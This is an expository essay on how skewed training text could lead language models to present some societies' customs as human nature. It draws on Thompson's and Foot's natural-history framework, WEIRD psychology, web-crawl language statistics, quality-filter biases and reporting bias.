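# Skewed training text and an AI's natural history of human beings

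## What a natural history of humans is, and how an AI could build one from text

Neo-Aristotelian naturalism is the view in moral philosophy that virtues are good in a human being in much the same way that sound roots are good in an oak. Its best-known defenders, Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse, hold that an unjust person is defective in the way a lame horse is, because each falls short of a standard that comes with being that kind of living thing. Applying such a standard requires a description of how the kind lives, called its natural history. Botanists and vets supply one for oaks and horses. For human beings, much of the material is in writing, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, train on more writing than any person could read. If most of that writing comes from a few societies, a description of human life drawn from it could present those societies'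 customs as traits of the species, and people who live differently would then be classed as defective humans.

### The jelly on the reef

In *Apprehending Human Form*, the philosopher Michael Thompson explains natural history with a story. An expert on jellyfish travels to a distant reef and finds an odd specimen. It has many secondary mouths for its size, its tentacles are short, and its bell, the upper part of the body, is extremely thin and spreads over the rest like an umbrella. The expert first guesses that it is a freak, perhaps a cross jelly (a known species) whose development a pollutant has disrupted. But the expert then finds that the reef is full of jellyfish just like it, and so is a second reef many miles to the south, too far away for the same pollution to reach. At some point the expert decides that this is a new species, names it the umbrella jelly and starts a monograph on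 it.

The expert correctly observed that the first specimen's tentacles were short, but compared them with those of the wrong kind of animal. Tentacles that short would be a bad deformity in a cross jelly, so the expert concluded that the specimen was stunted and that something had harmed it. It was actually an umbrella jelly, and was healthy apart from perhaps a few broken tentacles.

During the fieldwork, the expert comes to make five types of judgment, which Thompson labels A to E. Doctors and dentists make the same five types about people.

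| Type of judgment | On the reef | At the dentist's |
|---|---|---|
| A. Membership of a life form | This is an umbrella jelly. | This patient is a human being. |
| B. Natural history | The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles. | Humans have 32 teeth. |
| C. Description of an individual | This one is swimming upward. | This patient is cutting a wisdom tooth. |
| D. Soundness or defect in an individual | This one is defective in that it lacks a tentacle. | This patient's bite is defective in that a molar is missing. |
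| E. General standard | An umbrella jelly that lacks a tentacle is defective in that respect. | A human being who lacks a molar is defective in that respect. |

In this vocabulary, a life form is the kind of living thing an individual is. Its natural history is the whole connected system of true natural-historical judgments about it. These judgments use the timeless present ("first it is an egg, then a polyp, then a medusa"). They contain no "all" or "most", because they do not report what all or most members of the kind do. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot gave the example that humans have 32 teeth, which is true although very few people have all 32.

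The other types depend on natural history. When a particular jelly's bell contracts, the animal may be swimming or reacting to a predator, and an expert can tell which only by knowing how umbrella jellies swim and defend themselves. An organ can be a reproductive organ in an animal that has never reproduced and never will, because of what such organs do in the species. General standards depend on natural history even more. Thompson says they "transpose our natural historical judgments into an evaluative key", so whoever writes a monograph on how umbrella jellies live is also, indirectly, writing most of the standard for a good one.

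### From wolves to justice

Foot's book *Natural Goodness* (2001) applies this pattern to morality. As *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* (Lott, 2018) puts it, it belongs to wolves to hunt in packs. Foot takes from Anscombe the term "Aristotelian necessity" for something a creature must have or do because its good depends on it (quoted in the blog post *Notes on "Natural Goodness"*, 2014). A wolf that feeds on the kill without joining the hunt is therefore defective. So is a honeybee that does not dance to show the others where the nectar is, and Levy (2009) stresses that both are defective even if they do not themselves suffer for it. Human beings also depend on one another, and they live badly where nobody keeps promises or respects anyone's rights. But while wolves go after the good things they see, humans act on some idea of what is good, so the will is what should be evaluated in a human being.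 On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philippa Foot* (2018), vices are defects in how a person responds to reasons, and the case for justice and charity rests on facts about what human beings need. An unjust person is defective in the same way as the free-riding wolf, but can also be blamed for it.

Foot built in some protection against hasty verdicts. In the conversation with Voorhoeve she compared a peacock's tail with the small patch of blue on a blue tit. The peacock needs its colours to get a mate. As far as Foot knew, the blue tit does nothing with its patch, so a bird without one is odd but not defective. She also denied that human good is just survival and reproduction. An inability to have children is a defect, in her technical sense, but a decision not to have any need not be a defective choice. These safeguards work only for someone who already knows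 which features matter in the creature's life, and that is hard to work out for humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that, because people can live in so many ways, it is reasonable to ask whether there is one characteristic human life at all. Foot's answer relies on very general facts, such as that humans reason about what to do and have needs that their reasoning cannot ignore. That seems the right level of generality, though it leaves a lot of room for error about what the needs are.

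### Life form, way of life, second nature

The human life form, a way of life and second nature can be confused, and the differences are easiest to see in speech. Human beings speak a language, which is a fact about the human life form. People in Portugal speak Portuguese, which is a fact about a way of life, meaning the shared customs, institutions and norms of one society. A woman who grew up in Lisbon speaks Portuguese without thinking about it and winces when a foreigner gets a verb wrong. These dispositions, which she acquired by growing up among particular practices, are part of her second nature.

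Nobody thinks that speaking Tamil instead of Portuguese is a defect. People confuse difference with defect much more easily when they judge how others marry, raise children or treat old people. This is partly because they judge with their second nature, and what they grew up with does not feel to them like one arrangement among several.

Naturalists need the distinction as much as their critics do. According to Thompson, one puzzle the theory should solve is why calling an act unjust seems a deeper criticism than calling it bad manners or unfeminine. His answer is that etiquette and femininity rest on convention, whereas judgments about justice and prudence are meant to be among the five types. In another essay, *The Representation of Life*, he sets aside the "picturesque customs of the world" and suggests that there is a more general standard of rationality, the same for all humans, and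 that something like justice may belong to it.

Neither essay offers a test for deciding whether a given norm is local custom or part of being human. Thompson says that people come to grasp practical truths by growing into the practices of a particular place, but that explaining how they learn a general truth from a local practice is a "very difficult problem" that would take another essay or a treatise. He also complains that moral philosophers rarely state the scope of their claims. For example, someone who judges in the trolley problem whether one may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five might be working out what follows from the practices of Western modernity, or might mean the judgment to hold for any rational being, including Martians.

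Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" makes it easier to confuse the nature of the species with the practices of a society. Some readers take it to mean the life of human beings as such, including hunger, pain and talk. Others take it to mean the shared practices of a community, in which case there are many human forms of life. Wittgenstein used the phrase sparingly and did not settle which he meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "the human form of life" when explaining Foot's view of the species, but a reader with a background in anthropology could easily think it refers to a community's practices. A writer who shifts from one sense to the other within an argument ends up treating a society's practices as the nature of the species, possibly without anyone noticing. Using "life form" for the species and "way of life" for the society avoids this.

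### How a language model learns from text

A language model starts out as a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Its developers assemble a huge body of text, called a corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. After the words "the bride wore", a model will learn to give "white" a high probability and "red" a lower one if such sentences in the corpus usually continue with "white". In the second stage, post-training, developers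 train the model further on sample conversations and on scores for its answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing text. This stage can greatly change how the model answers, including how carefully it hedges, but most of the model's information about how people live still comes from the corpus.

Writing about people is full of sentences of all five types, and a model that predicts such writing well can produce them on request, even though nobody in this process sets out to write a natural history. A user who asks how humans mourn their dead or bring up their children will usually get an answer in the same timeless present as the monograph on the umbrella jelly.

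The part of the theory that Thompson cares about most complicates the comparison of the model to a naturalist. He argues that people know some things about their own life form without observing anybody. A man carrying a camera upstairs to put it away knows what he is doing before there is much to watch, and he can conclude by reflection that he belongs to a kind of creature that acts on intentions. A Martian could learn the same fact about humans only by observing them. On this view, moral knowledge may also be the kind that people have without observation.

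A language model does not bear the human life form, so if the account is right, its position is more like the Martian's. Its evidence is much better than a telescope's, though, since most of it is testimony from people who know human life from the inside. But their particular backgrounds also shape what they write. Thompson says each of us must recognize our basic practical judgments as the result of our own upbringing and reflection. The testimony therefore contains the writers' second nature along with whatever they know about the species, and a reader who has only the text has no simple way to separate the two.

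Such a model may be like a naturalist who has seen mostly one reef, as in a slightly altered version of the story. Suppose the expert has spent years on a single reef and has written in the monograph that the umbrella jelly feeds at dusk near the surface. On another reef, the same species feeds at noon and further down, and the expert relies on the monograph to pronounce that population disordered. The expert had the wrong species in the original story, but here the mistake is in the monograph. This version is the one that matters for people, because a bad entry about them can't be resolved by discovering that they belong to a different kind. Someone has to correct the monograph, either by deleting "at dusk" or by finding something more general that is true on both reefs, such as that the umbrella jelly feeds when its prey is nearby.

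Whether the comparison is fair to language models depends first on how lopsided their training text is. That text typically includes many pages about the other reefs, some by people who live there and some by visitors.

### Psychology's narrow sample

Human scientists have already made this kind of mistake. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that behavioural scientists had been drawing conclusions about the species from people in Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. They relied on a count by Arnett (2008), who found that 68% of the subjects in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007 came from the United States, and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples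 and 80% of the samples from other countries consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and his colleagues estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to be a research subject as a random person from outside the West.

The researchers lived in much the same places as their subjects, with 73% of first authors at American universities and 99% at Western ones. They nonetheless wrote about "people" or "humans", frequently without a caveat. The counts are nearly two decades old, but they still illustrate the habit of generalizing from a narrow sample. That habit matters because the samples were not typical of humans in general. Henrich and colleagues reviewed the comparative studies and found that WEIRD subjects were often at the far end of the range.

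Their clearest case is the Ultimatum Game. An experimenter gives two strangers a sum of money to divide. One of them, the proposer, offers the other a share. If the other, the responder, accepts, both keep their parts, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. But subjects in industrialized countries, most of them students, typically offer 40 to 50% of the money and often reject offers below about 30%. The pattern was so steady that in 2000 Nowak, Page and Sigmund built an evolutionary model to explain it. The model produced the students' behaviour only after they changed the rules to let players know how their partners had acted in earlier rounds. They concluded that humans evolved a capacity for fairness and punishment in a world where reputation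 was nearly always at stake.

Anthropologists and economists then took the game and related ones to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in Africa, Amazonia, Oceania, Siberia and New Guinea. In some of the smallest, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them, roughly as the evolutionary model had predicted before its makers added reputation. In almost half of the societies, people became more willing to reject offers that were too generous, which students do not do. Groups that were more involved in markets or took part in a world religion made higher offers. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the student results may measure a particular set of norms for dealing with money and strangers, norms that spread with large, complex societies. They also imagine that Nowak and his co-authors had been Tsimane, forager-farmers of the Bolivian Amazon, with only Tsimane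 results to explain. Nowak's group would then have seen no need to add reputation to the model, and their evolutionary theory would have neatly explained a different human nature.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, object that the variety in these games need not reflect deep psychological differences, because players in different places may interpret the situation differently. Two proposers with the same sense of fairness might make very different offers if one thinks of the money as a windfall to share and the other thinks of it as wages. This is a good objection to the claim that fairness itself varies, but it does not support the original inference from students' offers to what human beings are like. If anything, it adds a way for that inference to fail, since one would need to know how the players understood the game before comparing their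 offers.

Henrich and colleagues expected people everywhere to share a great deal, but they argued that nobody could tell shared traits from local ones with such a sample. Researchers can also mistake a shared trait for a local one, and Henrich and colleagues may have done so with their most famous example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A study from the 1960s compared 16 societies and found that American undergraduates saw the strongest effect, while San foragers of the Kalahari seemed not to see it at all. Henrich and colleagues attributed the illusion to growing up among carpentered corners. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, call the idea that culture produces the illusion "almost certainly false". The illusion also occurs in non-human animals and in people born blind who later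 gain their sight, and the older field data are inconsistent. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported a stronger effect in two forest-dwelling peoples of India than in the English. The dispute is not over, but if Amir and Firestone are right, psychologists taught for decades that Western surroundings produce an illusion that is in fact a trait of the species.

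## Whose writing is in the training text

Psychologists got their narrow sample by recruiting whoever was nearby, but a training corpus becomes narrow in several steps, most of which people don't usually think of as sampling. People must be able to write, and their writing has to reach a computer where a crawler can find it. Filters then discard much of what the crawler collects, developers decide how much of each language to include, and hired workers write and grade the examples for post-training. Each step excludes some people, and they are largely the same people each time.

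### People who left no writing

Humans have existed for around 300,000 years and writing for a little over 5,000, so no texts exist from about 98% of human history. Everyone was a forager for most of that time. Training text can include what archaeologists infer about early foragers and what visitors have written about recent ones, but early foragers left no written accounts of their own views, such as what they thought they owed their relatives.

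Until mass schooling, which reached much of the world only in the twentieth century, the people who could write were mostly officials, clergy, merchants and the well-off, and more of them were men than women. Farm labourers, servants and slaves left few accounts of their own marriages, work or old age. The surviving records of them usually come from the people who employed, taxed, converted or tried them.

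The gap is smaller today but still large. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) gives three reasons why training text contains so little from people outside WEIRD countries: fewer of them can read and write, fewer are online, and AI companies have more trouble obtaining what they write. The paper cites a United Nations figure of 3.6 billion people without internet access in 2023. That is probably too high, since the UN's telecommunications agency estimated about 2.6 billion, but even that is about a third of humanity. Many of those who are online mainly send voice notes and private messages, which crawlers cannot collect.

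### What reaches the crawl

Writing on paper can enter the training text only if it survives and someone scans it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues note in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that archives have often preferred colonial voices to colonised ones. Scanning an archive copies that preference. The researchers also looked at Books3, a collection of copyrighted e-books that several developers have used for training. Its most prevalent authors were American and British, especially writers of romances, mysteries and children's books.

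Most of the text in open corpora comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit updates regularly. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills, lists 30 languages with each one's share of pages in the March 2026 crawl and its number of first- and second-language speakers. Dividing each language's share of pages by its speakers' share of the world's 8.3 billion people shows how over- or under-represented it is.

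| Language | Share of crawled pages | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1.15% | 10 | 0.12% | 9.5 times |
| German | 5.98% | 135 | 1.6% | 3.7 times |
| English | 41.06% | over 1,500 | 18% | 2.3 times |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99% | 1,100 | 13% | 0.38 times |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 | 4.5% | 0.15 times |
| Tamil | 0.049% | 85 | 1.0% | 0.05 times |

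Czech has about 200 times as many pages per speaker as Tamil. English has a lower figure than German only because so many people speak it as a second language. Counting only its native speakers, who number fewer than 400 million, would raise its figure above eight. The figures for some languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Assamese, are probably too low because language-identification software is worse at recognising them.

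English's share of the web depends partly on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, but a site can have any number of pages, and some sites have no single language. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, reports that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. A model trained on the crawl learns only from the pages that the crawler found. Common Crawl, the organisation behind the archive, has made a tiny start on finding more. According to its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), 67 volunteers had helped add over 4,700 addresses in languages other than English to the crawler's starting list.

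Language shares also hide differences between countries. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, used web addresses to assign a country to documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora made from Common Crawl. They found 1.33 billion documents in English from the United Kingdom and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. Their method could place only about a quarter of the documents, so there is surely more Chichewa than that, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Deliberately collected material in African languages is also scarce. Common Crawl describes a collection from the African Languages Lab as the largest validated African dataset of text and speech so far. It has 19 billion tokens in 40 languages, roughly one eight-hundredth of the English in FineWeb.

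Some outlets choose to leave the crawl. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced state-owned and state-funded media through the same two corpora. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the English pages from such media in 2013 and 93% by 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, which the controlled outlets mostly had not done. State media make up only about 0.2% of the English crawl, so the effect on the whole English crawl is small, but it shows how a corpus can get worse without any action by an AI company.

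### Text by a people and text about them

Web pages in a language may not come from people who grew up speaking it. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 6.8% of the Khmer pages. Governments control most of these outlets. State media also supply 6.8% of the Māori pages, but those broadcasters are independent. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that about a third of their combinations of language and country drew more than half their documents from a single website. In 83 combinations, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine translations. A model trained on such pages can learn a language's grammar but very little about how its speakers live.

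Text that appears to come from a group may also be an imitation. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in twelve open corpora. They asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read samples from C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl. Of the texts that had features of the variety, the readers judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things. Separately, about 12% of the texts that a program had flagged as African American Language shared long word sequences with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black American culture, but they are a poor guide to everyday conversation.

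Peoples who write little appear in corpora mainly because outsiders write about them. Anthropologists, economists, missionaries and journalists probably wrote most of what a model can read about the Tsimane, the Bolivian forager-farmers of the Ultimatum Game studies. Almost all of it will count as English or Spanish in a table of languages. Outsiders' accounts can be better in some ways, since a good anthropologist may well notice things that the Tsimane would never think to mention. But a visitor who sees a low offer has to find out whether the player regarded the money as a windfall or as wages, which the player already knows. If Thompson is right that people know some of what they are doing without observing themselves, visitors' reports leave out the kind of knowledge that his account of human nature depends on most.

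Outsiders also choose whom to write about. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examined the people in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The database lists English as a language for 29.8% of them, Czech for 7.4%, Hindi for 0.17% and Swahili for 0.06%. Some of these differences may reflect which national libraries uploaded their catalogues and how carefully editors filled in the language field. Still, a reader who took these entries as a sample of notable people would conclude that Czech speakers outnumber Hindi speakers by more than forty to one.

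Developers could in principle label each document by whether its writer belongs to the society it describes, but the available labels are much cruder. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn that their country labels, which come from web addresses, do not show where an author lives or what culture the author belongs to. A Filipino woman writing in English about her own wedding and an American tourist writing about one in Manila could easily get the same language label. Such cases are common. *M-GATE* notes that the Philippine internet is largely in English, so Tagalog, which has 80 million speakers, accounts for 0.01% of crawled pages.

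### What the filters keep

Raw web text is full of menus, spam and pornography, so developers filter it. A typical quality filter is a small program that scores each page by how closely it resembles a reference text the developers consider good. OpenAI's reference text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, consisted of books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on the discussion site Reddit. These sources were themselves skewed. Most of Wikipedia's editors are men, and few live in rural areas. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest sources were British and American news sites.

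Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter to see whose writing it favoured. They trained it to tell the reference sources from random web pages, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools was high quality. School newspapers suit this test because they contain similar kinds of writing from different neighbourhoods. For 968 of the schools, the researchers compared the average score with census and school data.

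Articles from bigger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. The average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, or where the urban share of the population was 14 points higher. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

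For a natural history of human beings, the differences between topics may matter more. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher, and those about Christmas, dresses and holidays scored about 6 points lower. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by a further 5 points. So the filter gave low scores to first-person writing about ordinary life, which is roughly what someone describing how humans live would most want to read. It also did not select for accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

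Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the question to jobs and countries. They collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creator, and used software to extract the creator's interests, occupation and location. Even before filtering, most of the sites with a known location were American or British, three-quarters belonged to organisations, and the individuals most often had creative or media jobs. Lucy and colleagues then took one other page from each site and ran it through six quality filters and four programs that identify English.

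In one test, researchers removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, so a filter that scored all groups alike would have removed 10% of each group's pages. The copy of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 23% of those by estate agents. A filter trained only on Wikipedia removed 20% of the pages by people who described themselves as "momma". When the researchers kept only the top tenth, the GPT-3 copy retained 38% of the pages by news correspondents. Five of the quality filters tended to give lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, although the relationship was weak.

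The programs for identifying English had a geographical skew. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, partly because it misread names and partly because many of the pages mixed languages. Unexpectedly, nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, and a country's GDP had no significant relationship with its scores, so the filters were not simply selecting for wealth. Much of their selection was by subject, and people in different jobs write about different subjects.

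Newer filters use different reference texts. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the filter for DCLM, a widely used open corpus from 2024. Its examples of good text are computer-generated answers to instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. FineWeb-Edu uses a classifier trained on grades that another language model, Llama 3, gave pages for educational value. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), this cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Developers have moved from selecting text that resembles an encyclopedia or a newspaper to selecting text that resembles a lesson. Lessons contain many general statements and few accounts of daily life, so the change probably does not improve the coverage of ordinary life.

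Newer filtering has not removed the social skew either, at least for dialect. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including recent ones, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so the older approach was not always worse. African American Language made up an estimated 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. These figures are rough, because the three native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts that the software had flagged, but the drop from FineWeb to its educational subset is still about thirtyfold. Dialect is only an indirect measure of class, though, so running the school newspapers through the new filters would be worthwhile.

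### How much of each language, and who grades the answers

After filtering, developers decide how often to train the model on each language. The English FineWeb holds over 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-2 holds over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. A word usually takes more than one token, so if a developer combined the two datasets without adjusting their proportions, English would make up perhaps 70 to 80% of the mixture. That is about four times the share of the world's people who speak English. Some of the English text is repeated, because FineWeb was deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls.

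Developers of multilingual models often raise the share of small languages. A common method samples each language in proportion to its share of the text raised to a power between 0 and 1. In the March 2026 crawl, English has about 840 times as many pages as Tamil. With a power of 0.3, which some multilingual models have used, the model would train on English only about 7.5 times as often as Tamil. But the extra Tamil comes from repeating the same pages, so the model gets more practice at the language without any text from additional speakers. The Tamil speakers who write online are unlikely to be typical of all 85 million.

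The English part of a multilingual mixture also goes through the filters described above. *Apertus* (2025) documents an open multilingual model whose English web text includes FineWeb-Edu and an educational subset of DCLM. A model can therefore be trained on plenty of text in other languages and still learn about English speakers from a very selective sample of them.

Contractors write the sample conversations for post-training and compare the model's replies, usually following a company's instructions. Some of these workers live in countries underrepresented in the crawl. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, some of whom worked directly for large technology companies. The workers reported low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic material. A worker who grades answers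 against someone else's guidelines has little room to object that people at home do things differently, so this work should not be counted as Kenyan influence on what the models learn about human life.

Raters on a small panel may also disagree, even when they can speak freely. The three readers whom Deas and colleagues recruited agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement fell to 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate for a model to produce, and to slightly below zero on whether it stereotyped Black Americans. The three came from one community and could recognise its language, but they did not share a view of what was acceptable, so a company that hired one of them would get that person's view.

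Other models now write some of the training text. The instruction data used to train the DCLM filter is synthetic, and Wilson and colleagues report that about 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to pretrain Microsoft's Phi-4 were too. Synthetic text recombines what earlier models learned rather than drawing on an author's own life, so people missing from those models' training text will mostly be missing from it as well.

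These measurements all come from open corpora, because the leading laboratories do not publish their training mixtures. Those mixtures may be more or less skewed than the open ones. *M-GATE* notes that some laboratories leave out certain small languages while others invest in them. Laboratories can also buy text that crawlers do not reach. Licensing a New York publisher's back catalogue would mostly add more of the same kinds of writers, whereas paying people in Malawi to record and transcribe their conversations would add new kinds. Nobody outside a laboratory can tell how much of each it has bought.

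## How counts in text turn into claims about what humans do

During pretraining, a language model's penalty of −log *p* is lowest, on average, when its probabilities match the frequencies in its corpus. Those frequencies are therefore a reasonable place to start when working out how a lopsided corpus affects a model's description of human life. The model doesn't look up a table of counts when someone asks how people live, though, and a good model does much more than count.

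### Two ways of adding up societies

Take the practice of putting a baby to sleep in a room of its own. Suppose for now that writers everywhere describe their own societies accurately, and that each text on the subject describes one family. The practice's apparent frequency, meaning the share of families in the corpus who follow it, is then

apparent frequency = *t*₁*p*₁ + *t*₂*p*₂ + *t*₃*p*₃ + …

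where *t* is a society's share of the text and *p* is the local prevalence, the share of that society's families who follow the practice. Someone who wanted to know about humanity would instead weight each society by its share of the world's population, *n*:

true frequency = *n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃ + …

Each society adds (*t* − *n*) × *p* to the error. These amounts cancel if the prevalence is the same everywhere, so a corpus written entirely in Ohio would be a good guide to whether babies sleep. The error is large when the societies that write most are also unusual, as Henrich and colleagues found WEIRD societies often are.

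The table works through a case with three societies. All its figures are invented.

| Society | Share of population | Share of text | Local prevalence | Adds to true frequency | Adds to apparent frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15% | 70% | 90% | 13.5 points | 63 points |
| Y | 45% | 20% | 20% | 9 points | 4 points |
| Z | 40% | 10% | 10% | 4 points | 1 point |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 26.5% | 68% |

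About a quarter of families follow the practice, but the text makes it look as if two-thirds do, even though no writer has said anything false.

### Who "people" are

Many texts about babies give advice or make general remarks, such as "people move the baby into its own room at six months". A writer in X writing for others in X has no reason to name the country. Someone explaining Z to foreigners is more likely to write that "in Z, babies sleep next to their mothers". As a result, X's practices appear as what "people" do, while those of Y and Z are attributed to a named society.

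Suppose that texts from X use the general wording in 80% of their mentions of the practice, and texts from Y and Z in 20%. Multiplying these rates by the text shares gives 0.56 for X, 0.04 for Y and 0.02 for Z, for a total of 0.62. X therefore supplies about 90% of the sentences about people in general. The apparent frequency among those sentences is (0.56 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.1) ÷ 0.62, or about 83%.

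Balancing the corpus, so that each society's share of the documents equals its share of the population, would remove only part of the skew. The overall count of families would fall to the correct 26.5%, but the wording of the documents would not change, so X's writers would still say "people" four times as often as the others. With 15% of the text, X would supply 41% of the sentences about people in general, and the apparent frequency in those sentences would be 46%.

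There is evidence of a similar default for gender. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In embeddings trained on over 630 billion words from a 2017 crawl, "scientist" and "researcher" had a similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical use, while "scientist" and "instead" had a similarity of 0.04. The researchers compared 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with lists of words for men and for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men by 0.465 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium-sized difference.

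Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in that crawl, so balancing the two counts would have changed very little. Bailey and colleagues also found that words for women were closer to stereotypically female traits than to stereotypically male ones, while words for men were about equally close to both. One would expect this pattern if writers treat men as people in general and women specifically as women.

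This type of embedding is outdated, since it gives a word one fixed representation and current models compute a new one for each context. The finding also concerns gender, so it doesn't estimate how strong the default is between societies, and the 80% and 20% above remain guesses. It does show that a default can exist in real web text even when the counts are balanced.

### What people leave out, and what they can't resist

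People don't write about a practice in proportion to how often it happens, although the arithmetic so far assumes they do. Gordon and Van Durme called this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), and measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". American motorcyclists had over 100,000 crashes in 2006 and American aeroplanes had 83, but mentions of plane crashes outnumbered mentions of motorcycle crashes by more than two to one.

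Obvious facts are scarce in text and scandals are plentiful, for two reasons. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people try to say as much as their listeners need and no more, so they rarely mention that a man has two legs. People also write about what interests them, however rare it is. Cyc, an old AI project that stored common-sense knowledge in a database, shows how such gaps can lead to false conclusions. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, it once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had no entries for anyone else from that time.

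Suppose a case of doing something is *r* times as likely to be written about as a case of not doing it. A practice with local prevalence *p* then has an apparent prevalence of *pr* ÷ (*pr* + 1 − *p*). If 1% of people do something shocking and *r* is 50, about a third of them appear to do it. If 90% of people do something boring and *r* is one third, only 75% appear to do it.

Reporting bias can therefore reduce the skew as well as increase it. Parents in X may rarely write that their baby has its own room, because nearly all babies there do, while visitors to Z may find it remarkable that mothers and babies sleep side by side and write about it at length. Both effects could lower the 68% in the table.

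But obvious facts do get into text indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. In the same way, a mother in X who writes "I heard her on the monitor and ran down the hall" takes it for granted that babies sleep in a separate room. So does a father who writes "he's still in with us, but he sleeps fine". A system that learns to predict such sentences has to pick up the expectation behind them. Presuppositions compensate well for reporting bias when the expectation holds for everyone, as it does with legs. When the expectation is a custom, they reveal what is normal where the writer lives, and readers elsewhere may not notice that they have learned something local.

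Current models clearly don't believe that murder is more common than hugging. Their training text includes crime statistics and much else that corrects the impression the news gives. This correction presumably works better when there is more other evidence. A few visitors' accounts may be the only evidence of the domestic habits of a society that writes little.

### Sentences that survive their exceptions

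A claim about what people do is usually a generic, like the entries in the umbrella jelly monograph. It has no quantifier such as "all" or "most", and it allows exceptions. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie notes in *Generics and the Structure of the Mind* (2007) that "Tigers are striped" is compatible with a few stripeless tigers. Allowing exceptions makes generics hard to correct. Someone who believes that people put babies in their own rooms can meet a family from Z, treat it as an exception, and keep the belief.

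People accept some generics even when most members of the kind are exceptions. Leslie proposed that this happens when the property is characteristic of the kind, for example because it concerns how the kind reproduces or nurtures its young, or when it is striking, like a danger one would want to hear about. So people accept "ducks lay eggs" although drakes don't, and "ticks carry Lyme disease" although many ticks don't. Where babies sleep is part of how humans nurture their young, so if Leslie is right, people will accept a generic about it even when the practice it describes is uncommon.

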